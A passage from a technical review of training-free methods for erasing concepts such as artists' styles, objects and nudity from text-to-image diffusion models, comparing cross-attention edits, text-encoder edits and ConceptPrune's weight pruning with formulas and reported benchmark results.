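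CARE adds little to the running time, but it has to be active whenever the model runs. Anyone with the open code could leave it out, as they could an output filter. Its gate depends on each value as the model computes it, so CARE cannot simply be converted into new weights.

### What exact preservation means for an image

With Double Projections, accuracy on the other classes in SD 1.4 fell by 2.4 points, although the method is supposed to leave preserved concepts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the text encoder, which gives "church" a different vector in "a photo of a church" than on its own. The method's preservation guarantee covers only the listed vectors and their weighted sums.

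Editing the embedding layers, as was done on FLUX, avoids this problem because a word enters the model as the same vector wherever it appears. Other classes still changed slightly on FLUX, possibly because the prompts contained words outside the preserve set.

In SD 1.4, an edit to the projections is certain to leave an image identical if all 77 embeddings of its prompt, and those of the empty prompt, are weighted sums of preserved embeddings. The keys and values then stay the same, and the edit doesn't change the rest of the U-Net. Preserving only the embedding of a name's last token is far from enough to guarantee this, because the end token and padding embeddings also describe the concept, and their keys and values can still change.

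Protecting whole prompts would use up the null space quickly. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues needed about eight dimensions to reproduce the end tokens of a typical prompt. At that rate, 96 prompts with nothing in common would fill all 768 dimensions. Real prompts overlap, so the limit should be higher, but it would still be far below the number of prompts people write.

Prompts that name both a target and a preserved concept are harder still. In "Snoopy beside a cat", the earlier word "Snoopy" affects the embedding of "cat", so it differs from the embedding on the preservation list. Even if the key and value for "cat" stayed fixed, a new key for "Snoopy" would change the softmax attention weights of all the tokens, including "cat". SPEED avoids this direct effect by leaving the keys unchanged, but the new values still alter the image features and therefore the queries in every later layer.

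## Choosing the layers, and editing larger models

TIME and UCE edit the key and value projections of every cross-attention layer. Editing fewer layers might disturb other concepts less, because it would change fewer weights. But the unedited layers would still receive the target's original embeddings, so a partial edit works only if those layers do not produce the target on their own.

### Finding the layers with LocoGen

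Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested this by giving different layers different prompts. In one example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while a few receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the picture loses the style, those few layers control it. The search procedure, LocoGen, works as follows:

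1. Choose a number of adjacent layers, $w$, and collect prompts that contain the concept, each with a counterpart that omits or updates it.
2. For every possible block of $w$ adjacent layers, generate images with the counterpart's embeddings in that block and the original embeddings everywhere else.
3. Score the images with CLIP. For a style or object, the best block is the one whose images match the original prompt least. For a fact, such as who the US president is, it is the one whose images best match the updated answer.
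4. Keep the smallest $w$ for which the best block passes a threshold.

Searching only adjacent layers keeps the search short. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model from 2023, has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 possible blocks of five adjacent layers. Without the restriction, there would be about 12 million ways to choose five layers.

The table gives the first layer of the best block. Where the paper gives conflicting values for $w$, the last column shows the range.

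| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| SD 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2–3 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3–5 |

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney. Basu and colleagues take its match with SD 1.5 as a sign that the architecture determines the locations more than the training data does. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the match is weak evidence. In DeepFloyd, a model with a different kind of text encoder, the best block was layer 12 for Van Gogh prompts and layer 16 for Monet prompts.

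Five people compared 132 pairs of images from the other four models, made with and without the swap, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5. Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of ratings were above 1, but that includes very slight changes. Only 37.5% of the ratings for styles were 4 or 5, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts.

### LocoEdit: the same formula in fewer layers

LocoEdit applies TIME's formula, with $\lambda = 0.01$, to the layers LocoGen selects. Like UCE, it pairs only the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor, but it takes them from several prompts. Since every desired output has the form $W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, the solution splits into two factors:

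$$W = W^{\text{old}} M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_i c_i^* c_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

$M$ depends only on the text embeddings and is the same for every layer. An edited layer behaves as if it had kept its old weights and received $Mc$ instead of $c$. LocoEdit therefore approximates LocoGen's swap, which makes the swap a more direct guide to editing than causal tracing. The approximation is incomplete because the swap replaces all 77 embeddings, while LocoEdit fits $M$ only to the last token of the name. The end tokens can still bring the style into the edited layers.

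On 320 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit of SD 1.5 and to 29.40 after an object edit. LocoEdit removed styles about as well as two fine-tuning methods and DiffQuickFix, a closed-form edit of the text encoder. It did slightly worse on objects, often changing some of an object's features and leaving the rest.

Basu and colleagues also claim that editing only the selected layers works better than editing all of them. Their evidence is sample images in which editing every layer gave wrong results for some objects and facts. They give no counts, and their comparison with other methods omits TIME and UCE, so the advantage of editing fewer layers remains unproven.

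LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, and the edited models produced images that made no sense. DeepFloyd uses the T5 text encoder, in which each token also receives information from later ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that redirecting only the last token of a name is therefore not enough, but that redirecting every token could destroy much of the prompt's meaning.

### From SD 1.5 to SDXL

LocoEdit also lowered the CLIP score for artists' styles less in SDXL than in SD 1.5. Novello and Tonello's *Empty SPACE* reports a similar decline for methods that edit every layer. A CLIP classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 86% of SDXL images after UCE was used to erase it, and in 92% after SPEED was used.

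In their nudity results, though, UCE was almost as effective on SDXL as on SD 1.5. On SD 1.5, it reduced the share of nude images from 66.9% to 39.4%, leaving 59% of the original number. On SDXL, it reduced the count from 61 images to 37, leaving 61%.

Novello and Tonello attribute the decline to the increase in key and value weights from 19 million to 340 million, arguing that information about a concept is spread across large, redundant matrices. The factorisation above casts doubt on this for UCE, whose solution also has the form $W^{\text{old}}M$. Adding layers or rows to the projections does not change $M$, and SDXL's longer embeddings (2,048 numbers instead of 768) make it easier to fit the same list of concepts. The decline more likely occurs because the edit misses some information about the concept. Besides the end tokens, this information can reach the U-Net through SDXL's summary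 vector of the whole prompt, which enters outside cross-attention.

### SPACE: adding a sparsity term

SPACE (Sparse Cross-Attention-based Concept Erasure), the method that Novello and Tonello propose, sets most of the edited weights to zero. It adds the absolute values of all the weights to UCE's objective $L(W)$, which includes the regulariser:

$$\min_W\; L(W) + \lambda \sum_{a,b} |w_{ab}|$$

To see the effect, take a single weight that the listed concepts do not involve, with old value $w_0$ and a regulariser of strength 1. The best new value minimises $(w - w_0)^2 + \lambda|w|$, which gives

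$$w = \mathrm{sign}(w_0)\,\max\!\big(|w_0| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.0225$, the value used for artists on SDXL, any such weight smaller than about 0.011 becomes zero and every larger one shrinks by that amount. The penalty applies to the weights, not to the changes in them, so SPACE also prunes weights unrelated to the target.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no single formula solves the whole problem. SPACE uses FISTA, an algorithm that repeats two simple formulas. Each round moves the weights against the gradient of $L$ and then shrinks them towards zero:

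$$W^{(k)} = T_{\lambda\gamma}\big(\theta^{(k)} - \gamma \nabla L(\theta^{(k)})\big), \qquad \theta^{(k+1)} = W^{(k)} + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\big(W^{(k)} - W^{(k-1)}\big)$$

$T_\alpha$ reduces every entry's absolute value by $\alpha$ and stops at zero. The second formula adds momentum by continuing partway in the direction of the last step, with $t_{k+1} = (1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_k^2})/2$. The step size $\gamma$ comes from the text embeddings of the targets, $C_e$, and of the preserve set, $C_p$:

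$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 2\big(\sigma_{\max}(C_eC_e^\top) + \lambda_1\sigma_{\max}(C_pC_p^\top) + \lambda_2\big)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the preserve set and the regulariser. The problem is convex, so the iterations converge to the global minimum. A thousand of them take less than two minutes on SDXL and require no backpropagation through the model.

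In the XL-scale models, 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights become zero. The compressed matrices take up 188 MB after the Van Gogh edit, compared with 630 MB for UCE's.

### Erasing Van Gogh from SDXL

The table shows how often the classifier recognised each artist after an edit that targeted only Van Gogh. Concept Ablation is a fine-tuning method.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
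|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| SPEED | 92% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 74% |

SPACE erased the most, but the classifier still recognised Van Gogh in nearly three quarters of the images. Recognition of Picasso, who was not the target, fell further than recognition of Van Gogh. But when SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso remained recognisable in 92% of images.

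Novello and Tonello ran two controls. The same iterations with $\lambda = 0$ gave images close to UCE's, and giving UCE's erasure term more weight made images worse without cleanly removing the style. The increase in erasure therefore comes from the sparsity term, but these controls do not show how much of it is due to general damage. Pruning SDXL to the same sparsity without naming a target would help to measure this. The weights reach their final sparsity early, when preserved artists are still hard to recognise, and further iterations then restore those artists, which suggests at least some general damage.

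On SDXL, 142 test prompts produced 61 nude images before editing, 16 after editing with SPACE, and 37 after editing with UCE. SPACE redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE targeted "nudity" because UCE gave worse results with SPACE's prompts. On Juggernaut-XL, another SDXL-based model, raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 reduced the number of nude images from 48 to 19, but made images for unrelated prompts differ more from the originals.

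### When text and image share attention

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. As *AttnRouter* (2026) points out, a U-Net has separate layers through which text enters, and the new design removes that separation. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) gives the formula for this joint attention. With subscript $t$ for text, $i$ for image and $\oplus$ for joining two lists of tokens, it is

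$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_t \oplus Q_i]\,[K_t \oplus K_i]^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right)[V_t \oplus V_i]$$

Text tokens now have queries too, so each layer updates them with information from the image. From the second layer on, the vector for "airplane" depends on the seed and the denoising step as well as the prompt. TIME and UCE need a fixed list of inputs, which these layers no longer provide.

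This results from joint attention, which not all transformers use. PixArt-α, for example, is a transformer that reads fixed text embeddings through cross-attention.

LocoGen's swap can still work if the model runs twice. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) run FLUX once with the target prompt and once with a neutral one. In selected blocks of the first run, they replace the incoming text vectors with those from the second. They select blocks by the average length of the vector that the target's tokens add to each image position. In FLUX, they found that copyrighted characters, places and celebrities were concentrated in fewer blocks than animals were. In PixArt-α, Picasso's style typically required swapping six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. They then fine-tune the selected blocks rather than solving for new weights in closed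 form.

Keys and values still have different roles. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" in FLUX changes which animal appears, while swapping the keys has little effect.

Another option is to edit the text before it enters the joint layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with Double Projections on FLUX. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a method that does this on Z-Image by training the layer that projects the text into the model. In Z-Image, text and image tokens share a single stream.

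### UCE and LocoEdit on recent generators

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and FLUX, which use joint attention, and on two sizes of Infinity. Infinity generates an image by predicting tokens instead of removing noise, and it reads fixed T5 embeddings through cross-attention.

LocoGen's original procedure assumes fixed text embeddings, so a substitute was used for SD3.5 and FLUX. It set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time, measured the drop in CLIP score on 100 COCO captions, and selected the three layers that caused the largest drop for editing. This finds layers that are important for prompts in general, which may not be the ones that control a particular style.

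A vision-language model, LLaVA, classified the images. Subtracting the paper's removal scores from 100% gives the share of images in which it still recognised the target:

| Model | Styles: unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | Objects: unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 62.1% | 58.5% | 38.2% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 15.6% |
| FLUX | 31.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 95.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
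| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 18.7% | 31.4% | 95.6% | 14.3% | 27.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 96.4% | 11.3% | 24.7% |

Neither method measurably removed styles from FLUX. Both have a removal score of about 67%, but unedited FLUX would score 68% because it draws these styles so poorly.

LocoEdit did much better on Infinity, where the text embeddings are fixed. But UCE removed objects more thoroughly from the two models with joint attention, so a closed-form edit can work even when the text vectors change between layers. These changes also do not fully explain LocoEdit's weakness on FLUX, because it edited layers 1 to 3, before the text had changed much. Editing three layers may be too little, because the text vectors still contain the target when they reach later layers. On Infinity, both methods also damaged other objects, which LLaVA recognised in about 70% of images instead of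 96%.

UCE did better at removing nudity from FLUX. It cut detections on I2P prompts from 605 to 173, compared with 335 for LocoEdit and 199 for EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for models like FLUX. But UCE also had the worst FID of the three, at 30.71, while EraseAnything scored 21.75 and the unedited model 21.32.

When Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten concepts one after another, applying each edit to the already edited weights, both closed-form methods performed much worse. Editing all the concepts at once worked better, but the results still got worse as the number of concepts grew.

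The paper's own method, BLOCK, acts on the layer that projects the text into the model. It replaces this layer with a network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a small number of active features, then redirects the target's features so that they produce the output for an empty token. On FLUX, BLOCK left the target style in 11.4% of images, while UCE and LocoEdit had no effect. On SD3.5, it left the target object in 32.0% of images, twice as many as UCE, but kept more of the other objects than UCE did.

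In SD3.5 and FLUX, Kumar and colleagues also had to replace a second component, which uses a summary vector of the prompt to adjust every layer. Edits to the attention projections don't change this component, which may be one reason UCE could remove objects from FLUX but not styles.

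## Editing the text encoder instead

In SD 1.4, a prompt affects the image only through the 77 embeddings that the text encoder produces. Editing the encoder therefore affects all 16 cross-attention layers without changing their key and value projections. It can also address residual information where it arises, because editing "airplane" inside the encoder can change what the end token and padding pick up from that word.

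The encoder has 12 layers. Each contains a self-attention part, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. ReFACT and EMCID edit MLPs, while DiffQuickFix edits self-attention. The three methods also differ in how much of the edit can be computed with a closed-form formula.

### ReFACT: one fact in one layer

Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, adapted ROME, the language-model method that inserts one fact into an MLP matrix. In their main example, the target concept is "The President of the United States", which SD 1.4 draws as Donald Trump, and the anchor is "Joe Biden". The edit has three steps:

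1. The software computes the memory key as ROME does, by averaging the input to the MLP's second matrix at the last token, "States", over several prompts that contain the target's name.
2. To obtain the memory value, gradient descent searches for a vector to replace the matrix's output at that token. The vector should bring the prompt's end-token embedding close to that of "Joe Biden" and keep it away from "Donald Trump" and from unrelated captions such as "a cat".
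3. ROME's formula changes the matrix so that the key returns this value.

Only the second step needs gradients. It uses the end token because CLIP's training compares images with that token's embedding. Write $E_v(s)$ for the end-token embedding of the target prompt $s$ with the new value $v$ in place, $x_1$ for the anchor, $x_2, \dots, x_N$ for the contrasting texts and $d$ for distance. The printed objective is

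$$v_* = \arg\min_{v} \frac{\exp d\big(E_v(s), E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp d\big(E_v(s), E(x_j)\big)}$$

Taken literally, this can favor the wrong result, because the largest distance dominates the sum. An embedding at distance 5 from Biden, 1 from Trump and 15 from the cat would score better than one at distances 1, 2 and 10. The search stops when a probability reaches 0.99, which suggests the code uses negative distances, so the nearest texts count most. The search takes at most 100 steps, and a whole edit takes up to two minutes, compared with less than a second for TIME.

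On the TIME dataset, ReFACT scored 98.2% for efficacy, 88.0% for generality and 79.2% for specificity, against 83.2%, 64.1% and 76.0% for the TIME method. Arad and colleagues also created the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD), with 100 edits that change who fills a role or what a thing looks like, such as making "apple" produce an avocado. Their counts by type, 46 roles and 64 appearances, add up to 110 instead. Each edit has five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not.

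In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) later retested ReFACT on RoAD, alongside UCE and their own method, EMCID. The first three rows of the table come from the original test and the last three from theirs.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
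| ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |
| UCE | 78.2% | 69.3% | 92.1% |
| ReFACT, second test | 92.9% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| EMCID | 94.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

TIME is badly suited to RoAD because it pairs words that two prompts share, and "apple" and "avocado" share none. For such cases, Arad and colleagues edited only the padding tokens. They also tried other adaptations of TIME, which all did poorly, and concluded that the gap between TIME and ReFACT comes from where the edit is made. UCE's results undercut this conclusion, because UCE edits the same matrices as TIME yet closes about 60% of the gap in efficacy and generality and more of it in specificity. A gap of 15 to 17 points remains in efficacy and generality, and some of that may come from ReFACT's search for a value rather than from the encoder.

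ReFACT is worse than TIME at small changes to faces. When the edit adds glasses to a celebrity, the person's whole face may change, and editing a different layer does little to prevent this.

Arad and colleagues also made 90 edits in sequence, and all three scores dropped only slightly. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that ReFACT performed poorly beyond 30 edits. Their test was harder because it redirected each ImageNet class to a similar one and measured a classifier's confidence in the new class, whereas Arad and colleagues only used CLIP to check which of two descriptions fitted the image better.

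### Causal tracing in an image generator

ReFACT edits a layer chosen by trial and error, which was layer 7 for the RoAD dataset and layer 9 for the TIME dataset, counting from 0. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead adapted causal tracing, the test used to choose which layer ROME edits.

As in language models, they added noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", then copied in one layer's activations at a time from a run without the noise. For layers in the U-Net, they did this at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if copying its activations restored the image's CLIP score with the original caption. They used 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colors and actions, and set the threshold for recovery from human ratings of a few examples.

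In the U-Net, the causal layers were scattered and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for the other three attributes, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered for actions. To the researchers' surprise, the cross-attention layers were mostly not causal.

TIME and UCE may still edit the right layers, because they change all 16 cross-attention layers, while restoring one layer leaves the noisy prompt in the other 15. For style, tracing may also partly show where the picture's content passes through rather than where the model stores the style. The U-Net's first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention layer, so at each step it can receive the style only from the partly finished picture. Copying its activations from the clean run therefore brings in features of an image that is already becoming a Van Gogh.

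Basu and colleagues found only one causal state in the text encoder, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. It was the same for all four attributes, and they got the same result with the larger encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. But in their later paper on LocoGen, they report that causal tracing was less effective on SDXL and DeepFloyd.

An edit can also work in layers other than the causal one. On the ten validation edits from RoAD, ReFACT reached at least 99.6% efficacy and 83% generality in every layer from 0 to 10.

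### DiffQuickFix: a formula for the first layer

Basu and colleagues used their tracing result to design DiffQuickFix, which edits the output matrix of the encoder's first self-attention layer. This matrix multiplies the vector that attention computes for each token from that token and the ones before it. Let $k_i$ be that vector at the last token of the target's name and $k_i^*$ the corresponding vector for the anchor. DiffQuickFix puts these vectors into TIME's formula in place of the text embeddings, so that the new matrix maps $k_i$ to roughly the same output as the old one produced for $k_i^*$. The nonlinear part of attention comes before the matrix and affects only $k_i$, which can be computed by running the prompt once. The edit takes less than a second and needs no gradients.

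When Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to later self-attention layers, the images changed little. They take this as evidence that finding the causal layer is necessary. But ReFACT works in every layer, which suggests a narrower explanation. Each layer of the encoder adds its output to a running total for the token. By the later layers, the total for "Gogh" already describes the painter, so replacing one layer's contribution with the anchor's is probably too small a change. ReFACT searches for a value that produces the right final embedding, so it can override what earlier layers have added. Editing the first layer may therefore be necessary only for edits that copy their values from an anchor.

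DiffQuickFix can also erase many concepts at once. When it removed 50 artists in one edit, the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names fell from 29 to 21. Basu and colleagues report no score for how well that edit preserved other concepts. After edits that each removed one concept, CLIP scores for nine other concepts hardly changed.

The edit also blocked some indirect descriptions. With "Van Gogh" removed, prompts for a "tormented Dutch artist" and for the misspelling "van gog" did not bring back the style, but "Starry Night painting" did. Similarly, after an edit redirected the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris.

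### EMCID: a joint edit of up to 1,000 concepts

EMCID (Editing Massive Concepts in Diffusion Models), by Xiong and colleagues, optimises a memory value for each concept, as ReFACT does, then inserts all the values with one formula per layer.

In the first stage, gradient descent looks for an offset $\delta$ to add to the MLP's output at the last token of the target's name. Let $c_\delta$ be the text embeddings of the target prompt with this offset, $c_a$ those of the anchor prompt, and $e_\delta$ and $e_a$ their end-token embeddings. The search minimises

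$$\mathbb{E}\,\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\delta) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_a) \|_2^2 + 0.01\,\| e_\delta - e_a \|_2^2$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy image of the anchor. The first term compares the U-Net's noise predictions for the two prompts, so it tests all the embeddings by their effect on the image. It also lets users supply photographs when they cannot describe the anchor in words.

In practice the noise term adds little. In a test with 100 edits, the full objective raised the classifier's confidence in the new class by 53 percentage points, compared with 51 for the end-token term alone. The damage to other classes was about the same.

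The second stage uses a version of MEMIT's update. With the memory keys in $K_1$, the optimised values in $V_1$, and $C_0$ estimated from a large set of image captions, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,(V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^\top\big[(1-\alpha)\,C_0 + \alpha\,K_1K_1^\top\big]^{-1}$$

At the default $\alpha = 0.5$, this is exactly MEMIT's formula. A higher $\alpha$ gives the new values more weight relative to the old ones. EMCID applies the formula from the first layer to the eleventh. It has to leave out the twelfth because no self-attention follows that layer's MLP to pass the change on to the end token.

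Each concept requires 200 gradient steps, which take up to 92 seconds on an RTX 4090, while the formula inserts 300 concepts within 10 seconds. A thousand concepts could therefore take nearly 26 hours on one card, although the searches are independent and can run in parallel on several cards.

The table shows which steps of the three methods are analytic:

| Method | Memory value | New weights |
|---|---|---|
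| ReFACT | Gradient descent, up to 100 steps | Formula, one MLP layer |
| DiffQuickFix | Original output for the anchor | Formula, one self-attention layer |
| EMCID | Gradient descent, 200 steps per concept | Formula, up to 11 MLP layers |

### How well quality holds with many edits

Xiong and colleagues used their method, EMCID, to correct 140 names that SD 1.4 depicts incorrectly, such as "snowbird", by redirecting each to a more common name for the same thing, such as "junco". On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 26.62 to 26.24 and the FID rose from 13.93 to 15.00. UCE damaged the model far more, with a CLIP score of 12.71 and an FID of 138.42.

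EMCID still did some damage that the COCO scores hardly show. The classifier's average confidence in unedited ImageNet classes fell by 14 percentage points. The edit also raised confidence in the correct class by 57 points on simple prompts but only 35 on varied ones.

The comparison does not show that the text encoder is a better place to edit. UCE preserved only 200 ImageNet classes, so about 41% of its listed concepts were targets, close to the proportion at which it had failed with artists. EMCID's $C_0$ came from a large sample of captions, so it also protected ordinary words. Giving UCE the same captions to preserve would make the comparison fairer.

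Xiong and colleagues followed UCE's experiment and redirected between 1 and 1,000 artists' names to "art", editing only layers 7 to 10. With fewer than 100 erasures, EMCID preserved the styles of 500 other artists only marginally better than UCE did. With more than 500, it preserved them far better, and its scores on COCO captions hardly changed even at 1,000. They report no results beyond 1,000 edits.

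The evidence that EMCID erases 1,000 artists' styles is also weaker than the evidence that it preserves other content. Xiong and colleagues show sample images of the erased styles, but their scores for this experiment cover only other artists and ordinary prompts. An edit too weak to remove a style would also preserve everything else, so judging erasure would require knowing how many of the 1,000 styles a classifier could still recognise.

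Erasing Van Gogh with EMCID, as with DiffQuickFix, left *The Starry Night*, which needed its own edit. EMCID also failed to remove nudity. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the many phrases that can imply nudity, and they applied UCE afterwards to remove it. In a model to which EMCID had already made 50 other edits, UCE removed 64% of nude images, compared with 65% on its own.

### Training the encoder to misdirect a concept

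Researchers have also erased concepts by training the text encoder. Kim and Qi list several such methods, including Safe-CLIP, which learns from matched safe and unsafe examples, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the encoder against adversarial prompts. Most of these methods need a large, carefully prepared dataset.

HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection) does without one. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the encoder's first layer but measure the result at its last. For prompts that name the target, they minimise

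$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \| h_t - s\,r_t \|_2^2$$

where $h_t$ is the final embedding of token $t$, $r_t$ is the direction it should take and $s$ sets the length. One version, HiRM-R, uses random directions. The other, HiRM-S, uses the embeddings of an anchor such as "painting". HiRM belongs among text-encoder edits, but it is not a closed-form method, since gradient descent finds all the new weights.

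Lee and colleagues separated the two layers because setting the goal in the first one damaged the model. When they trained the first layer's own output towards random directions, the detector found nudity in only 0.75% of images, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.0 to 18.7. They suggest that early layers hold features that many concepts share.

They also tested the closed-form methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. The table gives the share of images in which the target was gone and the share in which other concepts of the same kind were still recognisable.

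| Method | Style gone | Other styles kept | Object gone | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| DiffQuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM-R | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

DiffQuickFix does about as well as HiRM here, without any training. UCE scores low on preservation, but on Imagenette it left other objects as recognisable as before, so its settings may have been poor for this benchmark.

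HiRM's advantage is clearer for nudity. On I2P prompts, DiffQuickFix cut the share of nude images from 17.8% to 2.0%, and HiRM-S cut it to 0.7%. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.5 to 28.9 with DiffQuickFix and to 30.6 with HiRM-S. UCE performed about as well as HiRM-S, with 0.9% nude images and a CLIP score of 30.6.

### Replacing the encoder undoes the edit

Editing the text encoder leaves the U-Net able to draw the concept. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could restore Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning the encoder on his paintings. Anyone who runs the model can more easily put the original encoder back, without any training, because SD 1.4 uses the CLIP encoder that OpenAI published and stores it as a separate component.

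Cross-attention edits are easy to reverse in SD 1.4 too, since the original U-Net is also public. But a developer who edits a new model before releasing it can keep the original key and value projections private, which isn't possible for a text encoder that another company has already published.

The same separation makes an encoder edit easy to reuse. Kim and Qi point out that an edited CLIP encoder also works in other models that rely on CLIP. Lee and colleagues put their edited encoder into a Stable Diffusion model customised with a LoRA, and it still suppressed the target concept without retraining.

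Newer generators often have more than one text encoder. SDXL joins the outputs of two CLIP encoders, while FLUX uses CLIP for a summary vector and T5 for the embeddings of individual tokens. An engineer would need to edit each encoder, and ReFACT's procedure may not suit T5, which has no end-token embedding trained to match images.

Lee and colleagues edited only one of FLUX's two text encoders, replacing CLIP with an edited version and leaving T5 unchanged. On I2P prompts, HiRM-R reduced the share of nude images from 4.49% to 3.23%, while DiffQuickFix reduced it only to 4.44%. Combining HiRM-R with EraseAnything, which fine-tunes the image network, reduced the share to 1.57%, lower than either method achieved alone.

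Combining edits can cause damage if each assumes an unedited model. Lee and colleagues used HiRM-S to train a text encoder to remove nudity, then combined it with a U-Net from which 50 celebrities had been removed using SPEED. The celebrities stayed erased, but recognition of the people to be retained was 79.30%, compared with 88.48% for SPEED alone. This is probably because SPEED's null space protects the original encoder's embeddings, and the new encoder produces different ones. Editing the encoder first and then computing the cross-attention edit from its new embeddings should avoid this mismatch.

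## Removing concept-selective neurons

Editing the text encoder leaves the U-Net able to generate everything it could before. Another training-free approach is to find the parts of the U-Net that respond to the target concept and disable them. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) finds weights that matter more when the model generates the concept than when it doesn't, and sets them to zero.

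They prune the U-Net's feed-forward layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these, one after each cross-attention layer, and each layer processes every position in the image separately. One matrix and a nonlinear step turn the features $z$ at a position into a longer list of numbers, the hidden units $h$. A second matrix combines the hidden units into the layer's output:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h$$

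A neuron usually means one hidden unit. ConceptPrune removes something smaller, single entries of $W_2$, although Chavhan and colleagues call these entries "skilled neurons". (SPACE also sets weights to zero, but in the cross-attention projections.)

### Which weights to remove

1. The user writes pairs of prompts with and without the target. For Van Gogh, these are "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and the same for 19 other nouns. For a parachute, they are "a parachute in a park" and "a park", with a dozen scenes in all.
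2. The unedited model runs both prompts of each pair from the same seed. At each denoising step, the software records how active every hidden unit is at every position in the image.
3. Each weight receives two importance scores, one from the target prompts and one from the reference prompts. For the weight $w_{ij}$, which connects hidden unit $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|_2$$

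where $\|h_j\|_2$ is the square root of the unit's summed squared activations over all prompts and positions.

4. The software marks a weight if its target score is among the top $k$% in its row of $W_2$ and is also higher than its reference score.
5. It repeats this for the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then sets every weight to zero that it marked at any of them.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights, while ConceptPrune removes some of the highest-scoring ones.

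Here is the calculation for three weights in one row. All the numbers are invented, and the cutoff for the row's top 2% is 5.

| Weight | Unit's activation with Van Gogh | Without | Target score | Reference score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Removed |
| 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Kept |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.09 | 9.00 | Removed |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule, which can remove a large weight even if the model uses it almost as much for ordinary cats. Both scores contain the same $|w_{ij}|$, so comparing them only tests whether the hidden unit is more active with the target than without it. A 1% difference at just one of the ten steps is enough to pass this test.

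Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 2% for styles and objects and 1% for nudity. They chose the number of steps by looking at images. With too few steps, the concept remained in some pictures, and with more than ten, image quality fell noticeably. They suggest that style and shape form early in denoising and fine detail forms later.

The edit removes less than 3% of the entries in the second matrices, or about 0.12% of the model's weights (roughly a million). UCE edits 2.2% of the diffusion model.

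### Results on styles, nudity and objects

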